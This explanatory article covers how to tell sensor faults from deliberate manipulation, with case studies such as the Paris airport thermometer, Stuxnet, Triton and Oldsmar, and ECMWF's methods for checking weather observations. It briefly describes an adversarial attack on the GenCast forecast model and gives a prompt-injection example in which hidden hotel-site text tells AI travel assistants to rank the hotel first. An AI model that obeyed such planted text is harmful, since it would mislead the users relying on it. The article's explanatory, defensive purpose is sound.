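# Telling sensor faults from deliberate manipulation in AI systems fed by real-world data

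## What is a fault, what is manipulation, and why is it hard to tell them apart?

Many AI systems act on data that arrives from outside while they run. A weather model starts from satellite and balloon measurements, a self-driving car steers using cameras and radar, and a language-model agent (a chatbot that can also take actions) reads web pages and calls software tools such as calendars and databases. Some of this data is wrong, usually because of a corroded contact, a bug or a typing mistake, but occasionally because someone made it wrong on purpose. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed observe in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) that engineers have largely studied broken sensors and hacked sensors in separate literatures. An operator who sees an odd reading, however, has to consider both possibilities.

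A fault is an unintended error in the data. An attack, or manipulation, is a deliberate change to the data, the sensor or its surroundings, meant to mislead whoever uses the data. An anomaly is any unexpected reading or message, whatever its cause. Only intent separates a fault from an attack. Suppose a technician sets the thermometer in a vaccine store to read two degrees too low. This is a fault if the technician misread the manual, but an attack if the owner asked for it so that spoiled stock would pass inspection. The temperature log would be the same in both cases.

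Some of the literature uses "fault" more widely. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error and counts sabotage as a malicious fault. One of its examples is a person who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer until it makes errors that let an intruder past the software's security. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control, defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of some property from its usual condition, regardless of intent. A detector that follows that glossary will flag a worn valve and a hacked one alike. The word "adjudged" in the 2004 definition is useful because people decide what the cause was afterwards, often from evidence outside the data.

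### The path of a reading

An outdoor thermometer that supplies a weather forecast can give misleading readings because of conditions around it. Low sun may shine into its shelter, much as fog or glare may spoil the view of a car's camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists such conditions as environmental faults, but notes that they are not sensor faults in the strict sense of the car-safety standard ISO 26262. Somebody can cause a similar error deliberately by holding a heater beside the thermometer. The thermometer then correctly measures the temperature of the air that reaches it, so a technician who takes it apart will find nothing wrong. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) classes this kind of manipulation as in-band signal injection and gives the example of a bright LED that blinds a light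 sensor.

*SoK*, a 2025 review of sensor security by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, divides a sensor into four main parts. A transducer turns a physical quantity into a weak electrical signal, circuits amplify, filter and digitise the signal, an interface passes the number on, and a power supply feeds the rest. Any of these parts can fail on its own. Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan found in *Sensor Faults* that a defective analogue-to-digital converter made a chlorophyll sensor at one lake read four to five times too high. Attackers can also exploit these parts, because they respond to more than their designers intended. Microphones pick up ultrasound above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing, so attackers can hide voice commands there. Sound at the right pitch makes the tiny moving parts of an accelerometer resonate, and the device then registers motion that never happened. *Sensor Security* (2022)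 attributes the weakness to the transducer, which cannot distinguish genuine input from fake, and to the electronics behind it, which pass on whatever they receive.

The reading is then transmitted, and a radio link can lose, delay or duplicate it. An intruder in the gateway, the box that collects readings from many sensors, can rewrite it, withhold it or send an old one instead. Software then converts units, applies calibrations and merges the reading with others. In weather forecasting, the merging step is called data assimilation. It combines new observations with a short forecast (the background forecast) to estimate the current state of the atmosphere on a regular grid. A bug or a person with write access to the files can corrupt this step.

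The forecast model comes last. It may receive data in a different format from the one it expects, or it may react strongly to tiny changes that an attacker has computed. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) made Google's GenCast model predict extreme events that were not coming. They changed less than 0.1% of the measurements, by amounts that resemble natural noise. Their attack altered the grid after assimilation, so it is more direct evidence of a weakness in the model than of what one hacked satellite could do.

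Web pages and tool replies pass through comparable steps.

| Step | Thermometer reading | Web page | Tool reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Air around the instrument | The event or fact in question | The account, file or system that the tool queries |
| Capture | Sensor turns heat into a number | An author writes it down | The tool's code looks it up |
| Transport | Radio link, gateway | Web server, stored copy, search engine | Network connection to the tool's server |
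| Processing | Calibration, unit conversion, assimilation | Software strips the layout and shortens the text | Software sorts the reply into fields |
| Use | Forecast model | Language model | Language model |

It is a fault when an author misremembers a date, a stored copy shows last year's price, or a currency tool silently returns yesterday's rate. A seller who writes fake reviews is committing an attack, as is an intruder who edits the page or takes over the tool's server. The only danger in a temperature reading is that it may be wrong, but text can also contain instructions. In a prompt injection, someone places text in the data a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

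### Common faults and common attacks

The simplest fault is a bias, a constant offset, as in a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. It is also one of the harder faults to notice because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, the readings still rise by day and fall by night as correct ones do. Drift is an error that grows slowly, for instance as a humidity sensor ages. Some papers use the term differently. *Tureis* (2026), a work on smart homes, reserves "drift" for a gradual deviation, while the drift scenario in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) adds a constant offset. A stuck sensor repeats one value for longer than the real quantity could plausibly stay constant, like an iced-up wind gauge that shows zero during a gale. A spike is a brief jump. In Sharma and colleagues' data, one humidity sensor gave a single sample about three times as high as the rest.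 In a dropout the readings stop, perhaps because a cable has come loose. Clerical errors of unit or sign also occur, as when 68 °F is logged as 68 °C, or minus five as five.

How often sensor faults occur depends heavily on the installation. Sharma and colleagues searched data from four real deployments and found faults in less than 0.01% of the samples in one six-month dataset and close to 20% in a three-month one.

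Attacks take several forms. An intruder in a gateway can inject values, say by adding three bar to every pressure reading. A replay attack sends old, genuine readings in place of current ones. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them in a loop, so the control room saw normal operation while the damage went on. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) gives the technical account. Spoofed signals imitate the transmissions that a receiver expects. False satellite-navigation signals, for example, can put a ship in the wrong place on its own chart. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports that a Georgia Tech study of 367,000 vessels found 22 hot spots for such signals. The researchers saw spoofing activity in the Red Sea months before the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground there in May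 2025, according to Waqas (2026), in *367,000-Ship Study Finds Global GPS Spoofing, Red Sea Activity Before Grounding*. Physical interference acts on the sensor or its surroundings, as when a loudspeaker overwhelms an ultrasonic distance sensor with ultrasound. Planted text might be an instruction in white letters on a hotel's website for AI travel assistants to rank the hotel first.

Many of these attacks look like ordinary faults. An injected offset looks like a bias, a slow ramp looks like drift, and jamming looks like a dropout. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou, 2020) shows pressure readings from a water-distribution test plant during a staged leak attack and during a fault similar to a leak. The two sets of readings look the same to a statistical detector.

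*On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (Roy and Dey, 2023) describes when an attack can be told apart from a fault. In its model, an attacker sends false commands to a machine's actuators (its motors and valves) and leaves the sensors alone. An attack of size α pushes the machine's state by Bα, and a fault of size f pushes it by Ef, where B and E hold the directions in which each can push. In the paper's two-variable example, B is (3, 2) and E is (2, 5). These lie along different lines, so one can estimate the push from the measurements and check which line it is closer to. But if the attacker can choose α so that Bα equals Ef, the two pushes are identical and no measurement can separate them. Roy and Dey call such cases fault-mimicking cyberattacks. The problem is worst for a single sensor viewed by itself, because every error can only raise or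 lower its one reading, so for any fault there is an attack that matches it exactly.

Researchers have proposed conflicting rules of thumb for telling faults from attacks. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that faults are usually random, abrupt and short, while attacks are planned and last longer. Aljumaily and colleagues assume almost the reverse in their simulated oilfield, where faults persist and may develop slowly, and attacks appear as "abrupt or coordinated" changes. Neither pattern comes from records of real attacks. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) offers a sounder principle, that faults obey the physics of the equipment and attacks need not. But this helps only against careless attackers, because a careful one can imitate the physics of wear.

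### Detecting, locating and discriminating

Detection means deciding that something is wrong. Location, which control engineers call isolation, means finding which sensor, cable or page the problem came from. Discrimination means deciding whether a fault or an attack caused it.

Detection commonly starts from a residual, the difference between a reading and the value a model predicted for it. If the forecast for noon is 14.0 °C and the thermometer reads 14.6 °C, the residual is 0.6 °C. Suppose that when the thermometer is working properly, its residuals follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the operator sets the alarm threshold at three times that, 1.5 °C. The 14.6 °C reading would not trigger the alarm, but a reading of 17.0 °C would, because its residual is 3.0 °C.

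A false alarm is an alarm when nothing is wrong. A healthy residual crosses this threshold by chance about 0.27% of the time, which means a false alarm about every two and a half days at one reading every ten minutes. A missed detection is an error that raises no alarm. If the thermometer develops a bias of 1.2 °C, the error has a 73% chance of being missed at each reading. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 °C cuts that chance to about 34% but raises the number of false alarms to six or seven a day.

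The operator might check two neighbouring thermometers to find the source of the problem. If both agree with the forecast, the operator would suspect the one that read 17.0 °C. Neither the residual nor this comparison identifies the cause, because a failing circuit and a heater beside the shelter both give a residual of 3.0 at the same instrument.

Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study solar panels, batteries and similar small power sources. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, they treat telling a fault from an attack as an "inherently" different task from detecting a problem. They add software logs and program code to the physical measurements because they think the measurements alone are not enough to tell the two apart accurately.

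In an oilfield simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, detecting a problem was easier than identifying its cause. A classifier compared readings from fifteen instruments on four wells with a physical model of the site. It raised an alarm for every ordinary attack, after a median of 1.7 hours, and for 91% of the faults, after a median of 7.3 hours. When the alarm was raised, it identified the cause correctly in 42% of the attacks and 74% of the faults. The early evidence of an attack resembled a fault, but six hours later the figure for attacks had risen to 73%. These percentages depend on how the simulator generates faults and attacks, and some single-sensor cases were alike by construction, so they should not be applied to a real oilfield. It is more believable that a real system would also raise the alarm before it could identify the cause, if it could identify it at all.

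### Why the cause can matter

Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 19 plant engineers and security researchers, and 18 of them had no method for telling an attack from a fault. Yet a suspected attack can shut a plant for hours, while a maintenance crew often deals with a fault as the process keeps running. Two properties of attackers give a reason to ask about the cause, whether or not the responses should differ this much.

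Unlike an attacker, a fault does not adapt to the defence. A corroded contact keeps corroding at the same pace whatever threshold the operator picks. An attacker can watch what happens and try again, even without access to the readings. Xiao and colleagues note that indicator lights or the system's visible behaviour are enough to show whether an attempt worked. Knowing the checks also helps the attacker. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the physical model and kept the residuals near zero, the detection rate fell from 100% to 45%, and the classifier almost never attributed the cases it caught to an attack.

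An attacker can also strike several sources together. Suppose three sensors each give a bad reading 1% of the time, independently. At least two of them will be wrong at the same moment about 0.03% of the time, so a majority vote is very safe. But an intruder in the gateway that serves all three can falsify their readings together at any time. The independence assumption has some support for accidental faults, since Sharma and colleagues found no correlation in space or time among the faults in their four deployments.

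It can also fail for honest errors when many sources share the same software. In November 2008, the file of world temperatures for October contained 90 stations, out of 908, whose figures were identical to September's. Normally about 16 stations a year show such a repeat, mostly in the tropics, where temperatures barely differ between months. Gavin (2008), in *Mountains and molehills*, attributed the repeats to a programming error somewhere between the national weather services and the American agency that compiles the file. NASA's climate institute had already published a global figure that was too warm, and withdrew it within a day. Old, genuine readings had replaced current ones at dozens of stations at once, as they would in a coordinated replay attack, and some commenters on a sceptical blog quickly called it fraud.

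## When have people mistaken one for the other?

People have mistaken attacks for faults and vice versa, and some cases stay unresolved for months or years. One open case began on the evening of 6 April 2026, when the reading from the official thermometer at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport jumped several degrees above the afternoon's temperatures. It did so again on 15 April. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on this weather station, and Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, used its readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris.

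### The Paris thermometer

Reports differ on the size of the temperature jumps and the date of the second. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) uses the station's data and gives jumps of 4 °C on 6 April and 5 °C on 15 April. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports a peak of 22 °C on the evening of 6 April, after an afternoon average of 18 °C. Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* gives that peak as 21 °C. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) dates the second jump to 19 April, the day Polymarket switched to a thermometer at another airport, Le Bourget.

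The record for 15 April is more informative. According to Insurance Journal, the temperature had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and begun to fall when it rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time, as it does when air warms without gaining moisture. At 60% relative humidity, for example, air heated from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C would drop to about 44%. A broken temperature circuit would not normally affect the humidity reading, and neither would an intruder who altered only the temperature figure. The data therefore suggest that something heated the air around the instruments.

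The weather probably did not cause the temperature spike. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area recorded it. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, made the same point to DL News for *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, adding that a portable heat source held near the sensor for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees. Members of online forums speculated about a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter. Despite its headline, Travel Extra quotes no statement from Météo-France, the national weather service, that mentions a hairdryer.

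Travel Extra also quotes an innocent explanation from Sébastien Brana of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, who attributed the "aberrant readings" to work on the station's shelter the day before. The quotation is undated, so it might refer to either evening. Maintenance could explain a jump at one station, and perhaps a drop in humidity. It explains less well why there were two jumps nine days apart, both in the evening and both on days with unusually heavy betting. Maintenance records would be the obvious way to check.

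The case became famous because of the bets. DL News reports that on 6 April an account less than 30 days old turned a $735 bet on 21 °C into nearly $14,000. According to NPR, another trader staked $119 on 15 April, made a profit of $21,398, and then deleted the account. The second bet paid about 180 times the stake, so the market odds implied a chance of well under 1%.

On its own, a lucky winner is weak evidence of manipulation. People bet roughly $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, so someone was likely to profit from any surprise. People also tend to look for suspicious winners only after the surprise has happened. The betting volume and the size of the $119 bet are stronger evidence, because volume on each day was more than twice the usual level for April and the bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager. These facts point to a motive, but they don't show that anyone was near the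 thermometer.

Météo-France had evidence that outsiders lacked. Its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and by 23 April the agency had filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. It cited "physical findings" on one of its instruments but did not say what they were. If those findings are marks of interference, they may be the best evidence in the case, but nobody outside the investigation can judge them yet.

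The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to OFAC, the national cybercrime office. On 17 July, France's gambling regulator, ANJ, still wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked" and named neither a suspect nor a method (*Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). It had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket the day before. *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026) lists the risk of manipulated bets among the regulator's reasons, but a regulator can act on that risk without establishing what happened to this thermometer. Deliberate heating is still the most likely explanation on the public evidence, though it is unproven. Polymarket let the disputed results stand, and Mealha reports that it refunded nobody.

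### Attacks that looked like breakdowns

Unlike in Paris, where people suspected an attack almost at once, engineers at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, had good reason to suspect ordinary breakdowns. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed, and the model in use, the IR-1, broke often even without sabotage. In *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), the journalist Kim Zetter writes that up to 10% normally had to be replaced each year. For a plant with about 8,700 centrifuges, that is up to 870 machines a year.

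Albright, Brannan and Walrond, in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in a few months around the end of 2009. That was a lot, but a bad batch of parts could have caused that many failures. Unnamed officials told the New York Times in 2012 that the people behind the sabotage had wanted the Iranians to blame poor parts or their own incompetence. The officials also said the breakdowns had mystified the plant's staff.

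In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found Stuxnet while investigating Windows office computers in Iran that kept restarting. Its purpose was still unclear. By November, analysts at the security company Symantec had found that part of it acted only on certain motor drives, made by one Finnish and one Iranian company and running between 807 and 1,210 Hz. It raised the drives to 1,410 Hz, at another time slowed them to 2 Hz, and then returned them to 1,064 Hz. Albright and colleagues pointed out that 1,064 Hz was the normal operating frequency of the IR-1.

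On 29 November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. This was about seventeen months after the release of the earliest version of Stuxnet that Symantec analysed. The match between the code and the centrifuges is very strong evidence that Stuxnet was built to attack them. It is much less certain how many of the 1,000 machines it broke, since some would have failed anyway and Iran published no count by cause. Operators could hardly have told sabotage from ordinary failure using the control room's screens, which showed replayed readings.

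In the 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, by contrast, the operators saw the trouble immediately. The plant had Triconex safety controllers, small computers that shut down the process if it becomes dangerous. In June, one of these systems shut down part of the plant for no evident reason. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, examined the equipment and its logs. The engineers took the shutdown for a technical malfunction, and the plant went back to work (Sobczak, *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware*, 2019).

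This was a reasonable guess, because a safety controller stops the process when it finds a fault in itself as well as when it finds danger in the plant, so an unexplained shutdown usually means a bad component. But on 4 August there was another shutdown, and this time the owner called in outside investigators. Several controllers had gone into their safe state. Each controller has three processors that run the same program and compare results, and the investigators found that the processors' copies of the program had failed a consistency check. A failing memory chip might cause such a mismatch in one controller, but it is a poor explanation for mismatches in several at once.

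The deciding evidence was a program on an engineer's workstation. It was disguised as Schneider's own software for viewing logs, but it could rewrite the memory of the safety controllers. The security company FireEye described this malware, which it named Triton, in December 2017. It concluded that the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage. On this account, the malfunction the operators had noticed was real, but it came from a bug in the attackers' software.

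The correct diagnosis came about two months after the first shutdown, and it might have taken far longer if the attackers had not made a second mistake. In 2022 the US Justice Department published charges against an employee of a Russian research institute and attributed both shutdowns to the malware. No court has tested the charges, but the malware itself leaves little doubt that this was an attack, whoever carried it out.

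### Attacks that may never have happened

On 8 November 2011, a pump that had been switching on and off burned out at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the control system's logs and found a connection from a Russian internet address. Two days after the failure, the state's terrorism and intelligence centre circulated a report that hackers had stolen a contractor's password, entered the system from Russia and destroyed the pump. The news spread quickly as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American water utility.

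The Russian connection was genuine, but it dated from June, five months before the pump failed. The username in the log belonged to Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped to set up the control system. He was on a family holiday in Russia when the utility phoned to ask for help with some data, and he logged in from there. Nobody rang him before circulating the report, according to Zetter's *Comedy of Errors Led to False "Water-Pump Hack" Report* (2011). Federal investigators later interviewed Mimlitz and went through the logs, and on 22 November the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

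This took twelve days from the first report. A Senate subcommittee that reviewed the affair in 2012 concluded that the original reports were wrong about almost everything except that a pump had burned out. The investigators found no hacker, and they explained the one piece of evidence that had suggested one. Pumps wear out, so the failure needed no further explanation.

The water plant at Oldsmar, Florida, is a harder case. On the morning of 5 February 2021, an operator saw the mouse pointer on a control computer move by itself. The operator wasn't concerned, because supervisors often connected to the computer remotely. Early that afternoon, by the operator's account, the pointer moved again, and the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, went from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Water plants use a little lye to control acidity, but large amounts are dangerous. The operator reset it immediately,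 and the water supply was never affected.

The county sheriff announced three days later that someone had hacked the plant. On 11 February the FBI and other federal agencies issued an advisory that also described unauthorised access by unidentified people, probably through TeamViewer, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Oldsmar soon became a standard example of the danger hacking poses to water supplies.

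Two years later, in 2023, Al Braithwaite, who had been Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, told a conference that the FBI had found no sign of access from outside. He said the employee who reported the change had probably made it by hitting the keyboard. The FBI said only that it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident.

Those two claims are quite different. Braithwaite was not a neutral witness, since the incident reflected badly on the security of the city he had run. A lack of confirmation also doesn't prove that no one broke in, particularly as the plant's computers reportedly shared one password for remote access, which would make it hard to tell users apart. Nor does a keyboard mistake easily explain a pointer that moves by itself, unless the operator misremembered or a colleague was connected. The attack is unconfirmed, and a mistake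 seems quite possible.

### The evidence that settled each case

| Case | What the operators could see | What changed the judgement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Sudden warming at one station, with a drop in humidity | Neighbouring stations, betting records and an inspection all raised suspicion | Complaint within 17 days; unproven in mid-July |
| Stuxnet | Broken centrifuges, apparently normal readings | Analysis of malware from computers elsewhere | About 17 months |
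| Triton | Unexplained safety shutdowns | Malware on a workstation, after a second shutdown | About two months |
| Illinois | A burned-out pump | An interview and a closer look at the logs | 12 days from the first report |
| Oldsmar | A moving pointer and a changed setting | The FBI could not confirm an intrusion | About two years; still uncertain |

Readings from the affected equipment did not settle the cause in any of these cases. They came closest in Paris, where temperature and humidity together point to real heat, and the neighbouring stations make a natural cause unlikely. Even there, the readings cannot show whether the heat came from a bettor with a hairdryer or a careless repair crew. To find out, someone has to inspect the instrument, check who visited it or trace the money.

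People can also misread evidence from outside the sensor readings. The log at the Illinois utility was accurate, but people took a foreign address for a foreign attacker and overlooked the five months between the login and the pump failure. A phone call to the person named in the log would have prevented the mistake. Investigators could make a similar mistake with the Paris bets if they treated a large win as proof of tampering. In both cases, it helps to ask whether an innocent explanation would leave a trace that investigators can check, such as a contractor's travel dates or a maintenance record.

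How certain investigators can be also depends on the kind of evidence they find. Malware built to rewrite safety controllers has no innocent explanation, so finding it nearly settles the question of intent. Establishing that nobody attacked is harder. The Illinois investigators managed it because they could fully explain the suspicious login. The Oldsmar investigators found no comparable explanation, and their inquiry ended without evidence of an intrusion.

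These five cases cannot show how often people get the cause wrong, or which mistake is more common, because they are famous for being surprising. Engineers correctly diagnose worn pumps and faulty thermometers every day without making the news, and no list of attacks can include one that everyone still believes was a breakdown. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to record what operators first believed about every anomaly at a set of sites over some period, then independently establish the cause of each one.

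## How do systems that expect honest errors check their data?

Weather forecasting has the most developed methods for checking instrument data automatically, because forecasters depend on thousands of stations, ships, aircraft and satellites that other people maintain. Forecasters mostly check for honest errors, such as a station with the wrong altitude on file. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that runs a leading global model, describes its checks in unusual detail. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, counted about 5.4 million pressure reports from land stations in the last weeks of 2008, too many to inspect one by one.

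*Variational Quality Control* (Holm, 2014) describes how ECMWF first removes implausible values, then thins out dense data, excludes sources with bad records and compares the remaining readings with the background forecast. ECMWF then adjusts the weight of each reading while computing the analysis, which is the estimate that data assimilation produces. Some centres also compare neighbouring stations in a separate step.

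### Plausibility, thinning and past record

A plausibility check rejects readings that fall outside set limits. JCSDA's *Generic QC Filters*, part of the manual for an American data assimilation package, gives an example for brightness temperature, a measure of the radiation that reaches a satellite. With limits of 240 and 300 K, readings of 200 and 340 K fail and one of 250 K passes. A reading can be wrong by 50 K and still pass, so this check catches only wildly implausible values.

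Readings that lie close together tend to share errors, so forecasters thin them, keeping some and discarding the rest regardless of whether they are good or bad. ECMWF's assimilation treats most errors as independent, according to its *IFS Documentation* (2026), so without thinning, a cluster of readings with one shared error would look like strong agreement. Healy (2023), in *In situ and actively sensed observations plus observation quality control*, describes a change from one reading every 100 km to one every 50 km for satellite radars that infer wind from the roughness of the sea.

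Forecasters also compare each source with the forecast over long periods and stop using those that are persistently or erratically wrong. They traditionally call the list of these sources a blacklist, but ECMWF's *IFS Documentation Cy50r1 Part 1 Observations* uses the term "blocklisting". Some excluded instruments work perfectly. Tavolato and Isaksen found a cluster of large departures from the forecast pressure at stations in Alpine valleys. The model's terrain was too coarse to include the valleys, so the model put the ground there too high, where the pressure is lower. ECMWF excludes these readings because the model cannot use them.

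ECMWF's log of data events records the emergency exclusion of an infrared instrument on the NOAA-21 satellite in March 2025, after its quality deteriorated. An earlier entry lists a cyber security incident at a South African telecommunications hub as the cause of a gap in surface and balloon reports. Dahoui explains on ECMWF's monitoring pages that automatic warnings draw attention to such events, and scientists then look for the root cause.

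This monitoring may matter more than any check on a single reading, according to *Atmospheric Data Quality Control and Its Impact on Data Assimilation* (Lorenc, 2009), a lecture from the Met Office, the UK's national weather service. Lorenc found it "surprisingly difficult to demonstrate" that checking individual readings consistently improves forecasts.

### Comparison with the forecast

The sources that remain still produce occasional bad readings. To find them, forecasters use the residual between each reading and the background forecast, and call it a departure. Both the instrument and the forecast have some normal error, so the limit depends on both. A reading fails if

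departure² > α² (σₒ² + σ_b²)

where σₒ is the standard deviation of the instrument's error, σ_b is that of the forecast's error, and α is the number of standard deviations that the centre tolerates. Suppose both errors are 0.5 hPa (hectopascals, the usual unit of air pressure), which is realistic for an automatic pressure sensor and a good forecast. Their combined standard deviation is about 0.7 hPa. If α is 5, the check rejects any reading more than 3.5 hPa from the forecast.

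This check can reject correct readings when the forecast itself is wrong. Near the centre of a deep storm, where forecasters most need those readings, the forecast can easily be off by more than 3.5 hPa. A better estimate of the forecast's uncertainty helps. If the forecasting centre knows that σ_b has risen to 2 hPa around the storm, the same rule accepts departures of up to about 10 hPa. Since 2011, ECMWF has used a set of parallel assimilations to estimate how this uncertainty varies with the weather.

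### The probability of a gross error

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that a reading is wrong, whereas a fixed limit treats a reading just inside it as good and one just outside it as worthless. Lorenc introduces the idea with two dice, one fair and one loaded to show a six 58 times in 60. Someone picks a die at random, throws it and gets a six. The loaded die is 5.8 times as likely to show a six, so the probability that it was the one picked rises from 50% to 85%.

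For a weather reading, the two possibilities are normal noise and a gross error. Normal noise follows a bell curve around the forecast. A gross error has nothing to do with the true value, so the model spreads it evenly over a range. The probability of a gross error G, given a departure d, is

P(G | d) = P(G) k / [P(G) k + (1 − P(G)) N(d)]

where P(G) is the prior probability of a gross error, k is one divided by the width of the range, and N(d) is the height of the bell curve at d.

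Suppose 1% of readings have gross errors, which are equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10 units, and the noise has a standard deviation of one unit. Then k is 1/20, or 0.05, and P(G) k is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. At a departure of 3 units, the bell curve has a height of 0.00443, and 99% of that is 0.00439. The probability of a gross error is therefore 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.00439), or about 10%. At a departure of 4 units, the height falls to 0.000134 and the probability rises to about 79%.

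The probability of a gross error changes so fast because the bell curve drops by a factor of 33 between 3 and 4 standard deviations, while the flat curve doesn't change. It also depends on the prior. If only 0.1% of readings had gross errors, the probability at a departure of 4 would be 27%. Lorenc warns that forecasters must account for this with their best instruments. A precise instrument has little noise, so a given departure amounts to more standard deviations, and the formula will reject the instrument's readings too often unless the prior for that instrument is low enough.

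### Neighbours and weights

In the Met Office system that Lorenc described in 2009, comparing a reading with the forecast only updated the probability that it contained a gross error. A "buddy check" against neighbouring stations updated that probability again, and the system rejected the reading if the probability was then above 50%.

Readings from neighbouring stations can greatly change the result. In the worked example, a station with a departure of 4 has a 79% probability of a gross error when considered alone. Suppose a nearby station also has a departure of 4, and the two stations' normal departures have a correlation of 0.8 because forecast errors affect both. Two matching gross errors would be much less likely than one bad forecast, so the probability of a gross error at each station falls below 1%. If the second station has a departure of zero instead, the probability at the first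 rises above 99.9%.

The calculation gets harder with more stations. Each reading can be good or bad, so 20 readings have more than a million possible combinations. Checking the readings one at a time is quicker but can give the wrong result. Lorenc gives an example with two neighbouring departures of −6 and −8. Judged separately, the first passes and the second fails, although the most probable explanation is that both are good. A gross error can also make the good stations around it look faulty.

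ECMWF does much of this checking while it computes the analysis. In the simplest form of data assimilation, a reading's weight does not depend on its value. In one of Lorenc's examples, the analysis always moves three-quarters of the way from the forecast to the reading. With a forecast of 0, a reading of 3 gives an analysis of 2.25, and a reading of 9 gives 6.75, even if the 9 is a typing mistake.

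ECMWF's variational quality control limits the damage from bad readings by multiplying each reading's influence by one minus its probability of gross error. In the worked example, a reading with a departure of 3 from the analysis keeps 90% of its weight, and one with a departure of 4 keeps 21%. The current system computes the analysis in four passes, running the earlier checks in the first and updating these weights in the later ones. If several stations report lower pressure than forecast, their readings pull the analysis towards them, which shrinks their departures, so they regain weight. ECMWF describes this as a type of buddy check. The system flags a reading as rejected when its probability of gross error exceeds 75%.

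### Keeping outliers at a reduced weight

The flat curve in the formula implies that a reading far from the forecast is almost certainly worthless. Tavolato and Isaksen tested this on 18 months of departures (differences between readings and forecasts), from February 2006 to September 2007. If gross errors were spread evenly, the number of readings would stop falling beyond a certain distance from the forecast. For almost every type of instrument, it kept falling roughly exponentially. Large departures were more common than under a bell curve, but departures of eight standard deviations were still much rarer than departures of four.

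Tavolato and Isaksen concluded that most outliers contain useful information. They think flat tails are rare because most stations are now automatic, so fewer people swap digits or confuse east with west, and because monitoring removes instruments that have failed completely. They acknowledge that the data cannot prove that instrument errors follow this pattern, since every departure combines the instrument's error with the forecast's.

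In September 2009 ECMWF replaced the flat curve with the Huber norm for most readings from stations, ships, balloons and aircraft. The analysis minimises a total penalty for disagreeing with the readings and the forecast. If errors follow a bell curve, the penalty for a departure of d standard deviations is d², so one large outlier can dominate the total. The Huber norm uses the same penalty up to a switch point c, and beyond that a penalty of 2c|d| − c², which grows linearly. A reading's weight is its Huber penalty divided by d². With c = 1, a departure of 4 has a penalty of 7 instead of 16, so its weight is 0.44.

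| Departure (standard deviations) | Probability of gross error in the worked example | Weight with the flat curve | Weight with the Huber norm, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 79% | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The Huber norm gives moderate outliers less weight than the flat curve does, but it still gives extreme ones some weight. Because a single outlier can no longer shift the analysis much, ECMWF relaxed the limit in its background check from about 5 standard deviations to about 15. It kept a limit to catch obvious errors, such as a temperature of absolute zero.

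The Huber norm improved the analysis of the storm Martin, which reached France on 27 December 1999. ECMWF's older method had rejected most of the pressure readings near the storm's centre, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa. People later checked the French readings by hand and found them all correct. When Tavolato and Isaksen reran the analysis with the Huber norm, every station had a weight of at least 16%, and the analysed storm was deeper and further west, closer to its position in the station readings.

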